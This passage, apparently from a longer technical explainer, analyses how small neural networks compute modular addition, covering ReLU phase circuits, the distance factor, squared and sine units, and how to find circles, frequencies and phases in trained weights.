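| 144° | 0.352 | 0.352 | 288° |
| 216° | 0.861 | 0.861 | 72° |
| 288° | 0.180 | 0.180 | 216° |

Each ReLU contributes an arrow that points in the direction of its output phase and whose length is the ReLU's output. The arrows add up to (0.229, 0.378), which is at 58.8 degrees, closer to 60 than the eight-ReLU circuit's result.

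In exact arithmetic, five ReLUs reading from one circle would answer all 12,769 pairs correctly for p = 113. The largest error, 1.52 degrees, is just below the safe limit of 1.59, and because 113 is odd, no two residues are exactly opposite. But in the worst directions, the right answer's score would exceed its neighbour's by less than 0.01% of its own value. Training rewards large gaps between logits, which favours using more units and circles than correct answers require.

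Evenly spaced phases are also a best case. If each unit's phase is random, the unwanted terms cancel only on average, and the typical error is about 3.2/√N of the wanted term, or 28% with 128 units. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves in Proposition 3 that random phases still give the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the layer widens, even when each unit's phases for a and b are unrelated.

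In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, 512 units serve four frequencies, an average of 128 each. They measured errors of 3% to 5%, far lower than random phases would give, so training appears to balance the phases and weights. Five perfectly placed units would give a similar error of 4.8%.

Yip and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the error from the weights alone, without running the network on every pair. The bound ranges from 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. It is loose because it adds up the largest possible error of every rectangle, while in practice many of the errors cancel. They say they do not know how to calculate the cancellation efficiently for uneven phases.

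### Sectors of the disc

When every unit in this circuit uses the same phase for both residues, x and y determine all the pre-activations. The possible inputs to the layer then fill a disc, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call the vector-addition disc.

Each unit switches on or off where its pre-activation is zero. Without a bias, this boundary is a straight line through the centre of the disc, at right angles to the unit's input phase. These lines cut the disc into sectors. Inside one sector the same units are always on, and each of them passes its input through unchanged, so every logit is a linear function of x and y. More generally, *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) notes that a ReLU network's function is continuous and piecewise linear, and that each linear piece covers a convex region with flat sides.

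Opposite units share a boundary line, which is another way to see why odd numbers of units do better. Eight units have only four boundary lines, which make eight sectors of 45 degrees each, while five units have five lines, which make ten sectors of 36 degrees each.

The layer stretches each sector to twice its width. In the eight-ReLU circuit, it sends an average (x, y) between 0 and 45 degrees to the point (x − y, √2·y). An average at 0 degrees stays at 0, and one at 45 degrees goes to 90. In the five-unit circuit, the sector centred on 0 degrees runs from −18 to 18 degrees. Apart from an overall scale, the layer keeps x and multiplies y by √5 there, so the sector then runs from −36 to 36 degrees. The ten sectors, each now 72 degrees wide, cover 720 degrees, or two full turns.

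A linear stretch correctly doubles the angles at the edges and middle of a sector, but it cannot correctly double all the angles in between. These inaccuracies cause the errors in the table. Using more sectors makes them smaller within each sector.

These sectors are different from the slices that give the pizza algorithm its name. There are 2p slices, two for each answer, while the number of sectors depends only on the hidden units. At p = 113, the ten sectors of the five-unit circuit cover 226 slices. Within a sector, the output weights separate the slices by linear scoring, so the network does not need a hidden unit for each answer.

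### Why the distance factor stays

No arrangement of these units removes the distance factor, because multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number: ReLU(3x) = 3·ReLU(x). The same is true of a layer without biases, and of any stack of such layers. If the average moves halfway towards the centre in a straight line, every logit halves, and so does the gap between the right answer and each wrong one.

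The length of the average is the distance factor, so this factor multiplies the logits regardless of the number of units or their phases. Adding units makes the direction of the computed point more accurate but cannot restore its length.

The earlier proof by Zhong and colleagues covers the pre-activations, and by the scaling argument, the factor passes through the ReLU and every later bias-free layer. Both arguments assume the circuit reads from a single circle. A unit that mixes two frequencies receives two averages with different lengths, so no single factor can be divided out.

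The same scaling causes errors on longer sums. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) studies this effect in two-layer networks whose input is the sum of the one-hot vectors of any number of residues. For 1 + 1, this input is twice the one-hot vector of residue 1, and for 1 + 1 + 1 it is three times that vector. A bias-free ReLU network gives both inputs the same logits up to scale, so it gives them the same answer, but the correct answers are 2 and 3. Such a network cannot get every sum right at two different lengths unless the lengths differ by a multiple of p.

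Huang and Li also prove that a network needs at least (L − p)/(p + 2) ReLU units to add L residues modulo p, so the number of units must grow in proportion to L. For two residues, this bound is negative whenever p is above 2, so it places no limit on the circuits here.

Sine units avoid the problem. Huang and Li show that two of them can add any fixed number of residues exactly. For two residues, one unit can compute sin(w_1(a + b)), and the other can add 45° for each residue to compute sin(w_1(a + b) + 90°), which is cos(w_1(a + b)). These are the two coordinates of the clock algorithm, with no distance factor. The sum wraps around automatically because sine is periodic, whereas a ReLU layer has to approximate the rotation with linear pieces.

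Trained networks can have biases, which break the scaling rule. In the network whose 44 units read from one circle, all the biases are positive, between 0.085 and 0.273, and most of the units have input weights of length greater than 1. Each boundary therefore passes a short distance from the centre instead of through it. This mainly affects averages very close to the centre, where the biases keep all 44 units on, so the layer is linear and cannot double an angle.

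## Obtaining a product without attention

Every circuit in the previous section uses the same phase for both residues, which puts the distance factor into the pre-activation. If a unit can use different phases, φ for a and ψ for b, a network can produce the clock's logits, cos(w_k(a + b − c)), without attention.

A unit can have different phases for a and b only if it has separate weights for each. A transformer with constant attention passes both embeddings through the same linear map, so each unit has one phase for both residues. A plain MLP can instead take two concatenated one-hot vectors, with 2p entries in total. Each unit then has separate weights for a and b, so training can set φ and ψ independently.

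### Squared units

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, worked out weights for such an MLP by hand. The units square their pre-activations instead of applying a ReLU, which keeps the algebra short. Write X = w_k a − φ and Y = w_k b − ψ, so that the pre-activation is cos X + cos Y. Then

(cos X + cos Y)² = 1 + ½cos 2X + ½cos 2Y + cos(X + Y) + cos(X − Y).

Squaring creates the product 2·cos X·cos Y, which appears here as the last two terms. Since X + Y = w_k(a + b) − (φ + ψ), one of them contains the angle of the sum, offset by φ + ψ. Gromov sets the unit's output phase to φ + ψ as well, so its weight to answer c is cos(w_k c − φ − ψ). Multiplying the square by this weight gives nine waves, each of the form cos(angle − phase):

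| Angle | Size | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| w_k(a + b − c) | 1/2 | 0 |
| w_k(2a − c) | 1/4 | φ − ψ |
| w_k(2b − c) | 1/4 | ψ − φ |
| w_k(a − b + c) | 1/2 | 2φ |
| w_k(b − a + c) | 1/2 | 2ψ |
| w_k(a + b + c) | 1/2 | 2φ + 2ψ |
| w_k(2a + c) | 1/4 | 3φ + ψ |
| w_k(2b + c) | 1/4 | φ + 3ψ |
| w_k c | 1 | φ + ψ |

The phases cancel only in the top row. If φ and ψ are independent and uniformly random across a wide layer, the other eight waves average to zero, leaving ½cos(w_k(a + b − c)). This is the clock's logit, with no distance factor.

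Gromov also spreads the units over all the frequencies, so that the cosines reinforce one another at c = a + b and nearly cancel at all other answers. At finite width the unwanted waves do not cancel completely, and Gromov's plots of the hand-set network for p = 97 show weak traces where c equals 2a, 2b or a − b.

The phases don't have to be random. Adding half a turn to ψ reverses the sign of cos Y and also of the output weight. Two units that differ only in this way together contribute

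The difference of the two squares gives a product of cosines: [(cos X + cos Y)² − (cos X − cos Y)²]·cos Z = 4·cos X·cos Y·cos Z, where Z = w_k c − φ − ψ.

Four such pairs, with (φ, ψ) equal to (0°, 0°), (0°, 90°), (90°, 0°) and (90°, 90°), give the four products in the addition formulas with the correct signs. They sum to exactly 4·cos(w_k(a + b − c)), so eight squared units are enough to compute the clock's logits on one circle.

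The same number appears in a theorem by Morwani and colleagues, which *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates. The theorem concerns squared networks that maximise the margin, the smallest gap between the right answer's score and the best wrong one. If such a network has at least 4(p − 1) units, every unit has a single frequency, its output phase is the sum of its input phases, and the units together use every frequency. This threshold is eight units for each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies.

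Trained networks come close to these weights. Gromov measured the output phase minus the sum of the input phases and found values concentrated around zero, more tightly with the AdamW optimizer than with plain gradient descent. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than the hand-set ones. Gromov attributes this to training, which can adjust the phases to cancel the unwanted waves better than random phases do.

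### ReLUs with independent phases

Gromov found numerically that the same weights work with ReLUs if the layer is wider, but had no proof. Proposition 3 of *Probability-Signature Dynamics* proves this, and the main step is a short calculation.

Let s = (X + Y)/2 and t = (X − Y)/2. The pre-activation is then 2·cos s·cos t, and because the phases are independent and uniform, s and t are too. ReLU(cos t) averages 1/π over a full turn, and reversing the sign of cos t doesn't change that average, so for fixed s, the unit's output averaged over t is (2/π)·|cos s|.

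The weight to answer c, written in terms of s, is cos(2s − w_k(a + b − c)). Multiplying it by |cos s| and averaging over s keeps only the second harmonic of |cos s|. That harmonic has coefficient 4/(3π), and the averaging halves it. The result is

(2/π) × (2/3π) × cos(w_k(a + b − c)) = (4/3π²)·cos(w_k(a + b − c)),

or about 0.135 times the clock's logit. This is the constant in Proposition 3.

With one shared phase, the integral from the previous section gives a different average:

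(2/3π) × |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| × cos(w_k(a + b − c)),

or about 0.212 times the pizza's logit. Over all distances between the two points, the distance factor averages 2/π, or 0.637, and 0.212 × 0.637 is 0.135 again. A shared phase therefore leaves the average strength of the signal unchanged but distributes it unevenly, from 0.212 when the residues are equal to zero when they are on opposite sides of the circle.

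To see how independent phases even this out, suppose that all the units have the same phase difference, δ = φ − ψ, and average over everything else. The output is then

0.212 × |cos(w_k(a − b)/2 − δ/2)| × cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

This is a pizza with a shifted distance factor. It still fails for some pairs, but δ determines which. Independent phases mix all values of δ, so every pair gets the same average factor. The distance factor in the standard pizza comes from using the same phase for both residues, and neither averaging the points nor applying the ReLU makes it unavoidable.

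Two values of δ already remove the blind spot. With δ = 0, a unit reads the sum of the two points. With δ = 180°, it reads their difference, which is longest when the points are opposite. For p = 12 and k = 1, half the sum and half the difference have these lengths:

| Pair | Half the sum | Half the difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8, 6 | 0.866 | 0.5 | 1.366 |
| 11, 3 | 0.5 | 0.866 | 1.366 |
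| 10, 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The total always lies between 1 and 1.414. Each δ uses the five evenly spaced phases from the previous section, which makes ten ReLUs. For 10 + 4, the five units that take the sum as input all output zero, but the other five produce a point at 58.8 degrees, close to the correct 60.

Random phases require many more units. With N units on one circle, the typical error in the right answer's logit is about 3.6/√N times the wanted term for ReLUs and 2.1/√N times for squared units. ReLUs therefore need about three times as many units for the same relative error, which fits Gromov's observation that ReLU networks need a wider layer.

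The guarantee in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* is looser still. For a given pair of residues, it bounds the chance of a wrong answer by 2p·exp(−NΔ²/72), where N is the number of units and Δ is the smallest gap between the average logit of the right answer and that of any wrong one. If every unit uses the same frequency at p = 113, Δ is only 0.0002, and the bound does not fall below 1 until the layer has about nine billion units. Spreading the units evenly over all 56 frequencies raises Δ to 0.136 and lowers the number of units required to about 21,000. Real networks need only a few hundred, so the proposition shows that the method works in principle but does not realistically estimate how many units it needs.

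As with shared phases, only the even part of the activation helps. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* reports results consistent with this at p = 113 with 2,000 units. Networks with squared units or ReLUs generalized well with suitable weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Networks with tanh, an S-shaped function with no even part, had very low test accuracy, and linear networks could barely fit the training data.

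A good fit to two waves doesn't show that a network's phases are independent. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to add residues modulo 59. The input gave some of the residues only through variables, such as b = 17. Attention retrieved the two numbers, and a 512-unit MLP added them. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal values, could read off the answer after this MLP but not before it. When given only the sum of the two transformed embeddings, the MLP on its own answered 99.94% of pairs correctly.

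They report that the pre-activations almost perfectly match a sum of two waves, which they write with separate phases α and β. But both numbers pass through the same linear map before the MLP adds them, so α and β must be equal in every unit. Their network is a good example of an MLP that adds without attention, but it still has the distance factor.

When an MLP has independent phases, its pre-activations form a torus instead of a disc, and its hidden layer can produce clock-like logits by itself. Such logits therefore do not prove that attention multiplied anything.

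### Extra peaks from a shared phase

Setting φ = ψ in the table for squared units makes the phases cancel in two more rows. The average output becomes

½cos(w_k(a + b − c)) + ¼cos(w_k(2a − c)) + ¼cos(w_k(2b − c)).

The last two waves add up to ½cos(w_k(a − b))·cos(w_k(a + b − c)), so the whole expression equals

cos²(w_k(a − b)/2) × cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

The squared distance factor is therefore another way of writing two extra waves, one peaking at c = 2a and the other at c = 2b.

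These peaks stand out when the network uses every frequency. For odd p, the sum of cos(w_k n) over all k from 1 to (p − 1)/2 is (p − 1)/2 if n is a multiple of p, and −½ otherwise. Applying this to the three waves gives every answer a score of −½, plus p/4 if c = a + b, p/8 if c = 2a and p/8 if c = 2b.

He et al. prove the same formula, up to an overall scale, as Proposition 4.2 (Theorem 4.2 in the paper's introduction). They call it a "flawed" indicator function because it has two extra peaks, whereas a true indicator is 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others. Their proof assumes that each frequency has the same number of units, N, that all units have the same strength, and that within each frequency the complex exponentials of the doubled phases sum to zero, as do those of the quadrupled phases. Three phases 120 degrees apart meet this last condition. The paper misprints the condition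 by putting the sum inside the exponential, which can never equal zero, when it belongs outside.

For 8 + 6 at p = 23, the right answer, 14, scores 5.25. There are false peaks at 16 and 12, which are twice 8 and twice 6, and these score 2.375 each. The other 20 answers score −0.5. He and colleagues rely on the softmax, the exponential step that turns logits into probabilities, to widen the right answer's lead. If the trained weights multiply these scores by G, the right answer leads each false peak by G·p/8, and the softmax makes it e^(Gp/8) times as probable as either one. They prove that the total error in the probabilities falls below any chosen ε once G is at least a constant times log(p/ε)/p, which training can achieve by enlarging the weights.

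If a = b, all three peaks fall on the same answer and the lead is four times as large. For 7 + 7 at p = 23, answer 14 scores 11 and every other answer scores −0.5. If the network uses every frequency equally, the lead is the same for all unequal pairs, because for prime p changing the distance between a and b only changes which frequency supplies which cosine. If it uses only four or five frequencies, the lead varies with the distance. In ablation studies with a fixed number of units, He and colleagues found that using all the frequencies with evenly spread phases gave the largest gap between the right answer and the wrong ones.

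He and colleagues prove this result for squared units, although they trained their main network with ReLUs. The same calculation for ReLUs uses the series for |cos t| from the previous section, with t = w_k(a − b)/2. When this series is multiplied by cos(w_k(a + b − c)), its second term again produces waves that peak at 2a and 2b. Each is a third as large as the main wave, compared with half for squared units. The third term produces dips at 3a − b and 3b − a, each a fifteenth as large as the main wave. A ReLU network with shared phases therefore approximates the indicator somewhat better than one with squared units.

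### Products from piecewise-linear squares

Huang and Li use ReLUs to compute products more directly. Their network's input is the sum of the one-hot vectors for a and b, so its units can't distinguish a from b or give them independent phases.

Write C = cos w_k a + cos w_k b and S = sin w_k a + sin w_k b for the coordinates of the summed points, and C₂ and S₂ for the same two sums at frequency 2k. Then

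cos(w_k(a + b)) = ½(C² − S² − C₂)

sin(w_k(a + b)) = C·S − ½S₂.

The product C·S is also a difference of squares, ¼(C + S)² − ¼(C − S)², so the two coordinates of the clock require four squares and two linear terms.

The linear terms remove the distance factor. ½(C² − S²) equals (1 + cos(w_k(a − b)))·cos(w_k(a + b)), which is twice the squared distance factor times the wanted cosine. Subtracting ½C₂ leaves only the wanted cosine. In the flawed indicator, C₂ and S₂ supply the waves that peak at 2a and 2b. Each wave depends on only one residue, so a linear path can subtract it.

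The earlier argument that a shared phase makes the distance factor unavoidable was for a circuit that reads from a single circle. It doesn't apply here because this circuit also reads from the circle of frequency 2k. The correction lowers the right answer's score when the residues are close together on the circle and raises it when they are far apart, which is consistent with the rule that linear terms give the right answer no advantage on average.

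To approximate a square, Huang and Li divide the interval from −1 to 1 into seven equal parts and join the points of the curve z² at the ends of these parts with straight lines. Eight ReLUs produce this shape, with an error of at most 1/49. Placing the bends at fixed values normally requires biases, but the entries of the input always sum to 2, so adding a constant to all of a unit's input weights has the same effect.

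The four squares take 32 ReLUs and the two linear terms take four more, because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for a total of 36 per frequency. Huang and Li use all p frequencies, from 0 to p − 1, so the width is 36p, or 4,068 units at p = 113. They prove that the output for the right answer then exceeds the output for every wrong answer by at least (25p + 20)/49, about 58 at p = 113. Exact squares would give a margin of 113. Frequencies k and p − k describe the same circle and its reflection, so about half the width would be enough, though the margin would also be about half as large.

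Independent phases require far fewer units where the architecture allows them. The ten-ReLU circuit needs 560 units to cover all 56 circles at p = 113, and its confidence varies by a factor of at most 1.414 on each circle. Even with shared weights, the network does not need accurate squares. A circuit of shared-phase ReLUs produces a point whose length is the distance factor, which ranges from 0 to 1. Subtracting 2/(3π) times (C₂, S₂) from that point leaves a multiplier between about 0.42 and 0.72. This takes only four more ReLUs per circle.

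Huang and Li use their construction to prove that a ReLU network with a known margin exists, and they do not present it as efficient. In their experiments, trained ReLU networks achieved much larger margins at smaller widths. Generalizing the construction to longer sums requires even more width. The general theorem guarantees a lead of p/2 with a width of about 4,900p for two residues and 131,000p for three. These figures are upper bounds, and Huang and Li attribute the rapid growth to their method of proof.

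### What sine units change

The two-unit sine circuit described earlier needs no products. A sine unit's input weight for residue a can be the angle w_1·a, so the pre-activation is the sum of the angles. But the circuit obtains its cosine coordinate by adding 45° for each residue. This gives the required 90° for two residues but 135° for three, so the same weights don't work for both. Huang and Li show that a bias removes this restriction, because it adds 90° once, however many residues there are. Two sine units with biases can therefore add any number of residues exactly.

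Without biases, one sine unit for each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies almost achieves this. If the residues add up to n, summing sin(w_k n)·sin(w_k c) over all frequencies gives p/4 at c = n, −p/4 at c = −n and zero elsewhere. When n is a multiple of p, every sin(w_k n) is zero, so all answers get the same score. The accuracy for odd p is therefore 1 − 1/p, the figure in Huang and Li's theorem.

The experiments used two-layer networks with 1,024 units, trained on sums of 2 to 19 residues and tested on sums of up to 811. With enough training data, the sine networks were nearly perfect at every length. The ReLU networks performed poorly even at the lengths they had trained on and fell to chance on much longer sums. A one-layer transformer that added three residues modulo 97 also needed substantially fewer training examples to reach high test accuracy with sine units than with ReLUs.

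Two units can represent the solution, but training is not guaranteed to find it. Huang and Li note that even the sign of sin(ax), with one adjustable number a, can fit every possible labelling of certain arbitrarily large sets of whole numbers, so a good fit to the training data proves little unless the inputs are bounded. The optimizer matters too. With plain stochastic gradient descent, sine networks still beat ReLU networks of the same width on three-residue sums, but they improved slowly and never matched their test accuracy with AdamW.

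## Finding circles, frequencies and phases in trained weights

An experimenter can check in six steps whether a trained network's weights match the pizza circuit:

1. Take the Fourier transform or the principal components of the embedding and look for circles.
2. Score how close the components are to pure waves.
3. Find the dominant frequency of each hidden unit, both in its input weights and in its output weights.
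4. Read the unit's input and output phases at that frequency.
5. Check that the output phase is twice the input phase and that the phases in each frequency cluster (all the units that share a dominant frequency) are evenly spread around the full turn.
6. Compare the cluster's output with the integral it should approximate.

### Circles in the embedding

A Fourier transform turns the embedding of residue a into a constant vector plus one term for each frequency,

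C_k·cos(w_k a) + S_k·sin(w_k a),

where C_k and S_k are vectors with as many entries as the embedding. Long vectors at a frequency mean that the embedding uses it. As a runs through the residues, the term traces a circle if C_k and S_k have equal lengths and are at right angles. Otherwise it traces an ellipse, or a line segment if the two vectors are parallel.

Principal components require a further check, because they can have any shape. Each component assigns one coordinate to every residue. Zhong and colleagues measure how much of that coordinate's variance lies at its strongest frequency and average the result over the first four components. They call this average the circularity:

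circularity = ¼ Σ_l max_k [ 2·|Σ_a v_l(a)·exp(i·w_k·a)|² / (p·Σ_a v_l(a)²) ]

Here v_l(a) is the coordinate of residue a on component l, and l runs from 1 to 4. A pure wave scores 1. A component that rises linearly across the residues and then drops back scores about 0.61, because the rest of its variance is at multiples of the main frequency. Zhong and colleagues call a network circular if the average score is at least 0.995. Their two main networks, one with constant attention and one with learned attention, score about 0.998.

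The formula scores each component separately, so four waves of four different frequencies would also get a perfect score without forming a circle in any plane. The experimenter must also check that the components come in pairs of equal frequency. The two waves in a pair are a quarter turn apart because principal components are uncorrelated.

### Networks that fail the circle test

Most networks that Zhong and colleagues trained fail this test, even though they add correctly:

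| Layers in the transformer | Share with circularity of at least 99.5% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.31% |
| 2 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 11.55% |
| 4 | 6.08% |

Some of these networks have the lines and looping curves mentioned earlier, and Zhong and colleagues leave open how those networks compute their answers. Non-circular embeddings were more common in one-hidden-layer networks that concatenate the two embeddings than in ones that add them.

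Other failures may come from principal components that mix two circles, which can happen even if the circles differ slightly in size. Suppose one circle is 5% smaller than the other and their cosine vectors are 89 degrees apart, with all the other directions perpendicular. Two of the four components then have about 2.7% of their variance at the wrong frequency. The circularity falls to 98.7%, and the network fails even though both circles are nearly perfect.

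The problem is worst when a network uses every frequency equally. He and colleagues trained such a network at p = 23, with 11 circles of similar size. If the sizes were exactly equal, any set of perpendicular directions would be a valid set of principal components, and a randomly chosen set would score only about 27%. The percentages in the table therefore probably understate how many networks have circles. A Fourier transform avoids this problem because it fixes the frequencies in advance, so the Fourier components should be checked before a low circularity score is taken to mean that a network has no circles.

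### The frequency and phases of a hidden unit

The hidden units may not use every circle in the embedding. In the main network of Nanda and colleagues, for example, the embedding had a sixth frequency that was largely unused. The next step is to look at the units themselves.

In a constant-attention network, the product of the matrices before the ReLU gives each unit's input weights uᵢ(a), and the product of those after it gives the output weights Vᵢ(c). These products omit the path around the MLP, which accounted for less than 3% of the logit variance in most of the networks Yip and colleagues trained.

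Both lists of weights have one entry per residue, so each has a Fourier transform. The dominant frequency is the one with the largest amplitude √(A_k² + B_k²), where A_k and B_k are the cosine and sine coefficients at frequency k. The phase is the angle of the point (A_k, B_k). For example, A_k = 0.5 and B_k = 0.866 give an amplitude of 1 and a phase of 60 degrees.

The amplitude should combine the cosine and sine coefficients, because a sparsity score that treats them separately depends on the wave's phase. He and colleagues track the sparsity of the frequencies with the inverse participation ratio, which divides the sum of the coefficients' fourth powers by the square of the sum of their squares. They treat the cosine and sine as separate coefficients, so a pure wave scores 1 if its phase is 0 degrees but only 0.5 at 45 degrees. A layer of pure waves with evenly spread phases averages 0.75.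 A score below 1 therefore doesn't imply that units mix frequencies.

Frequency labels can also cause mistakes. At p = 59, Zhong and colleagues list a circle of frequency 44, which is the reflection of the circle of frequency 15. Relabeling it as 15 reverses the sign of every phase. Phase doubling still holds if the input and output weights use the same label, but seems to fail if one uses 44 and the other 15.

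If a network has separate weights for a and b, each hidden unit's output phase should instead equal the sum of its two input phases. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes how to read all three phases from a ReLU MLP with 256 hidden units at p = 97. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) plots the output phase against the sum of the input phases for a network trained on a generalized form of modular addition, and the points lie close to the diagonal.

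### Reading one circle by hand

Zhong and colleagues print enough weights from one network for a reader to carry out these steps by hand. The network was trained at p = 59. It adds the two embeddings and passes the sum through two ReLU layers. The second ReLU layer has little effect because most of its inputs are positive. Removing it left the accuracy at 100% and slightly lowered the loss, from 6.20 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.89 × 10⁻⁷. The network is therefore effectively one ReLU layer between two linear maps.

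Zhong and colleagues then rewrote the weights in terms of the principal components of the embedding and of the output matrix. The components formed circles, and each input circle matched an output circle of the same frequency. Most hidden units had sizeable weights on only two input components and two output components, which belonged to a matching pair of circles. Each pair therefore operates almost independently, with its own group of units.

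The largest circle has 44 units with weights above 0.1 in magnitude. One unit computes ReLU(0.530x − 1.135y + 0.253), where x and y are the coordinates of the summed embeddings on this circle. The point (0.530, −1.135) is at 295 degrees, which is the unit's input phase.

To see what all 44 units compute together, Zhong and colleagues moved the input round a circle of radius 1, setting x = cos t and y = sin t. They combined the units' outputs using the weights to one coordinate of the output circle. The result was close to 8·cos(2t + 2), a wave at twice the input's frequency. (The 2 inside the bracket is in radians, about 115 degrees. It appears because the axes of the input and output circles don't line up.)

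They did not test phase doubling, but the printed weights pass the test. If the output phase is twice the input phase φ, each unit's output weight should be proportional to cos(2φ + 115°). The table shows this prediction for six of the units, along with the actual output weight divided by the length of the unit's input weights:

| Weights on x and y | Input phase | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
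| 1.193, 0.724 | 31° | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| 0.252, 1.247 | 79° | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| −1.180, 1.052 | 138° | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| −1.580, 0.000 | 180° | −0.42 | −0.45 |
| −0.478, −1.072 | 246° | −0.40 | −0.39 |
| 0.530, −1.135 | 295° | 0.96 | 1.06 |

All 44 units match the prediction to within 0.12. If they matched it exactly, the integral would give a combined wave of height 7.6, close to the 8 that Zhong and colleagues found. The two descriptions of the circuit therefore agree. The units follow the phase-doubling rule, and their sum doubles the angle.

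### Comparing a layer with the integral

Yip and colleagues tested the same account more systematically. They trained one-layer transformers with constant attention and 512 hidden units on 80% of the pairs at p = 59, and studied one in detail. Its key frequencies were 12, 18, 21 and 22.

In nearly all of the network's units, the input and output weights had the same dominant frequency. For most units, that frequency explained more than 96% of the variance in the pre-activation and more than 98% of the variance in the output weights. The remaining variance is partly systematic, since most units have a second frequency that helps when residues are on opposite sides of the circle.

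The output phase is close to twice the input phase. In the cluster of frequency 12, the line for exact doubling fits with an R² above 0.99.

The last step is to compare each cluster's output with the integral. Each unit's rectangle has a height equal to the integrand's value at the unit's phase and a width that comes from the unit's weights. Yip and colleagues calculated the error by brute force for the absolute-value half of the ReLU:

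| Frequency | Actual error | Proven bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

Both columns are fractions of the integral's average size. The actual errors are small enough that the sum over units is close to the integral on every input.

### What the proven bounds add

At p = 59 there are only 3,481 pairs of residues, so anyone can check the network's answers by running it on all of them. But this check treats the layer as a lookup table, so it would work equally well on a network nobody understood. It also becomes impractical when there are many possible inputs.

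Yip and colleagues prove their bounds without running the layer on every input. They lay the rectangles end to end in order of phase. The slope of the integrand never exceeds 2, so at a distance x from a unit's phase, the curve differs from the top of the rectangle by at most 2x. Adding up these maximum differences bounds the error in the area. A second term covers units whose output phase isn't exactly twice their input phase.

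None of these quantities depends on a, b or c, so a single calculation covers every input. It needs roughly one term per hidden unit, or 512 in total, while running the layer on every input pair takes about 1.8 million ReLU evaluations. The calculation time therefore grows linearly with the number of parameters and doesn't depend on the number of input pairs.

A short proof like this is evidence for the explanation because it relies on the explanation being right. If the output phases were unrelated to the input phases, the second term alone would be more than ten times the integral, and the bound would be uninformative. A bound below 1 means the phases and weights, together with the integral, account for a substantial part of what the layer does on all inputs.

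But bounds of 48% to 70% are too loose to prove that the network answers correctly. On a single circle at p = 59, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.994, so a much smaller error could reverse their order. The bounds also leave out the second frequencies and the path around the MLP. Yip and colleagues leave for future work a bound on the logits that includes every term.

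The method ignores any cancellation between the errors of different rectangles, so its simplest version would give a bound of about 18% even for 128 perfectly spaced phases. Uneven phases make the bound worse because rectangles laid end to end then drift away from the phases they represent. At frequency 12, imperfect phase doubling accounts for about a quarter of the bound.

### How many networks fit

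Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151 networks that differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the training pairs. Most had three to five key frequencies. The results were:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Input and output frequencies match in every unit | 100 of 151 networks |
| They fail to match in one to nine units | 27 of 151 networks |
| They fail to match in ten or more units | 24 of 151 networks |
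| Phase doubling has R² above 0.9 at every key frequency | 78 of the 100 networks |
| The average gap between phases exceeds the standard deviation of the gaps | 54 of the 100 networks |
| All the integration errors are below 0.1 | 295 of 358 circles in the 100 networks |

The frequency check ignores units whose largest component is a constant. For the 295 circles with small errors, the median bound was 0.40, on a scale where predicting zero for the integral gives an error of 0.85.

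Yip and colleagues conclude that numerical integration appears in most trained models. This is fair for the 100 networks that passed the frequency check, since 82% of their circles had small errors. The case is weaker for the full set of 151, because only 78 (52%) are known to have both matching frequencies and good phase doubling throughout. The 27 networks with a few mismatched units probably work in much the same way, since one mismatched unit out of 512 is enough to fail the check. For the 24 with more mismatches, the published counts don't show what the layer computes.

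### How evenly the phases need to be spread

The check on gaps is less informative than the others. In the main network's cluster of frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians, or 3.1 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.049 radians. Random phases would give a standard deviation about equal to the average, so this cluster is barely more regular than chance, although Yip and colleagues take the gaps as a sign that the phases are roughly uniform. The 44 units in the network that Zhong and colleagues printed are more evenly placed, with gaps averaging 8.2 degrees and a standard deviation of 5.4 degrees.

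The main network's integration error at frequency 12 is still far below what random phases would typically give, so the gaps between neighbouring phases are the wrong thing to measure. The unwanted waves cancel when the cluster balances as a whole, which can happen even if individual gaps are irregular.

He and colleagues measured the balance directly by multiplying every phase in a cluster by 1, 2, 3 or 4 and averaging the cosines and sines of the results. In their ReLU network at p = 23, all these averages were close to zero. These four multiples matter most for a ReLU layer. Before cancellation, the largest unwanted waves at these multiples are about 2.4, 3, 2.4 and 1 times as large as the wanted one, and the next largest is only a fifth as large. He and colleagues also found that units in this network had similar weight sizes, so no single unit could upset the balance.

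An experiment with hand-set weights shows how much this balance matters. He and colleagues gave a network 128 units covering every frequency, then confined the phases to part of the circle. In the table, the imbalance is the length of the average arrow when each unit contributes an arrow of length 1 at twice its phase. It follows from the width of the range:

| Range of phases | Imbalance | Loss |
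|---|---|---|
| 72° | 0.76 | 4.82 |
| 144° | 0.23 | 2.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 216° | 0.16 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 288° | 0.19 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 360° | 0 | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

With a range of 72 degrees, the network's loss is higher than the 3.14 it would get by giving all 23 answers equal odds. Widening the range from 216 to 288 degrees also makes the loss worse, even though it spreads the phases out more. The imbalance rises between these two rows too, and across all the rows the losses follow the same order as the imbalance. An experimenter checking for even spacing should therefore calculate these averages as well as look at the gaps.

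### Why training produces these patterns

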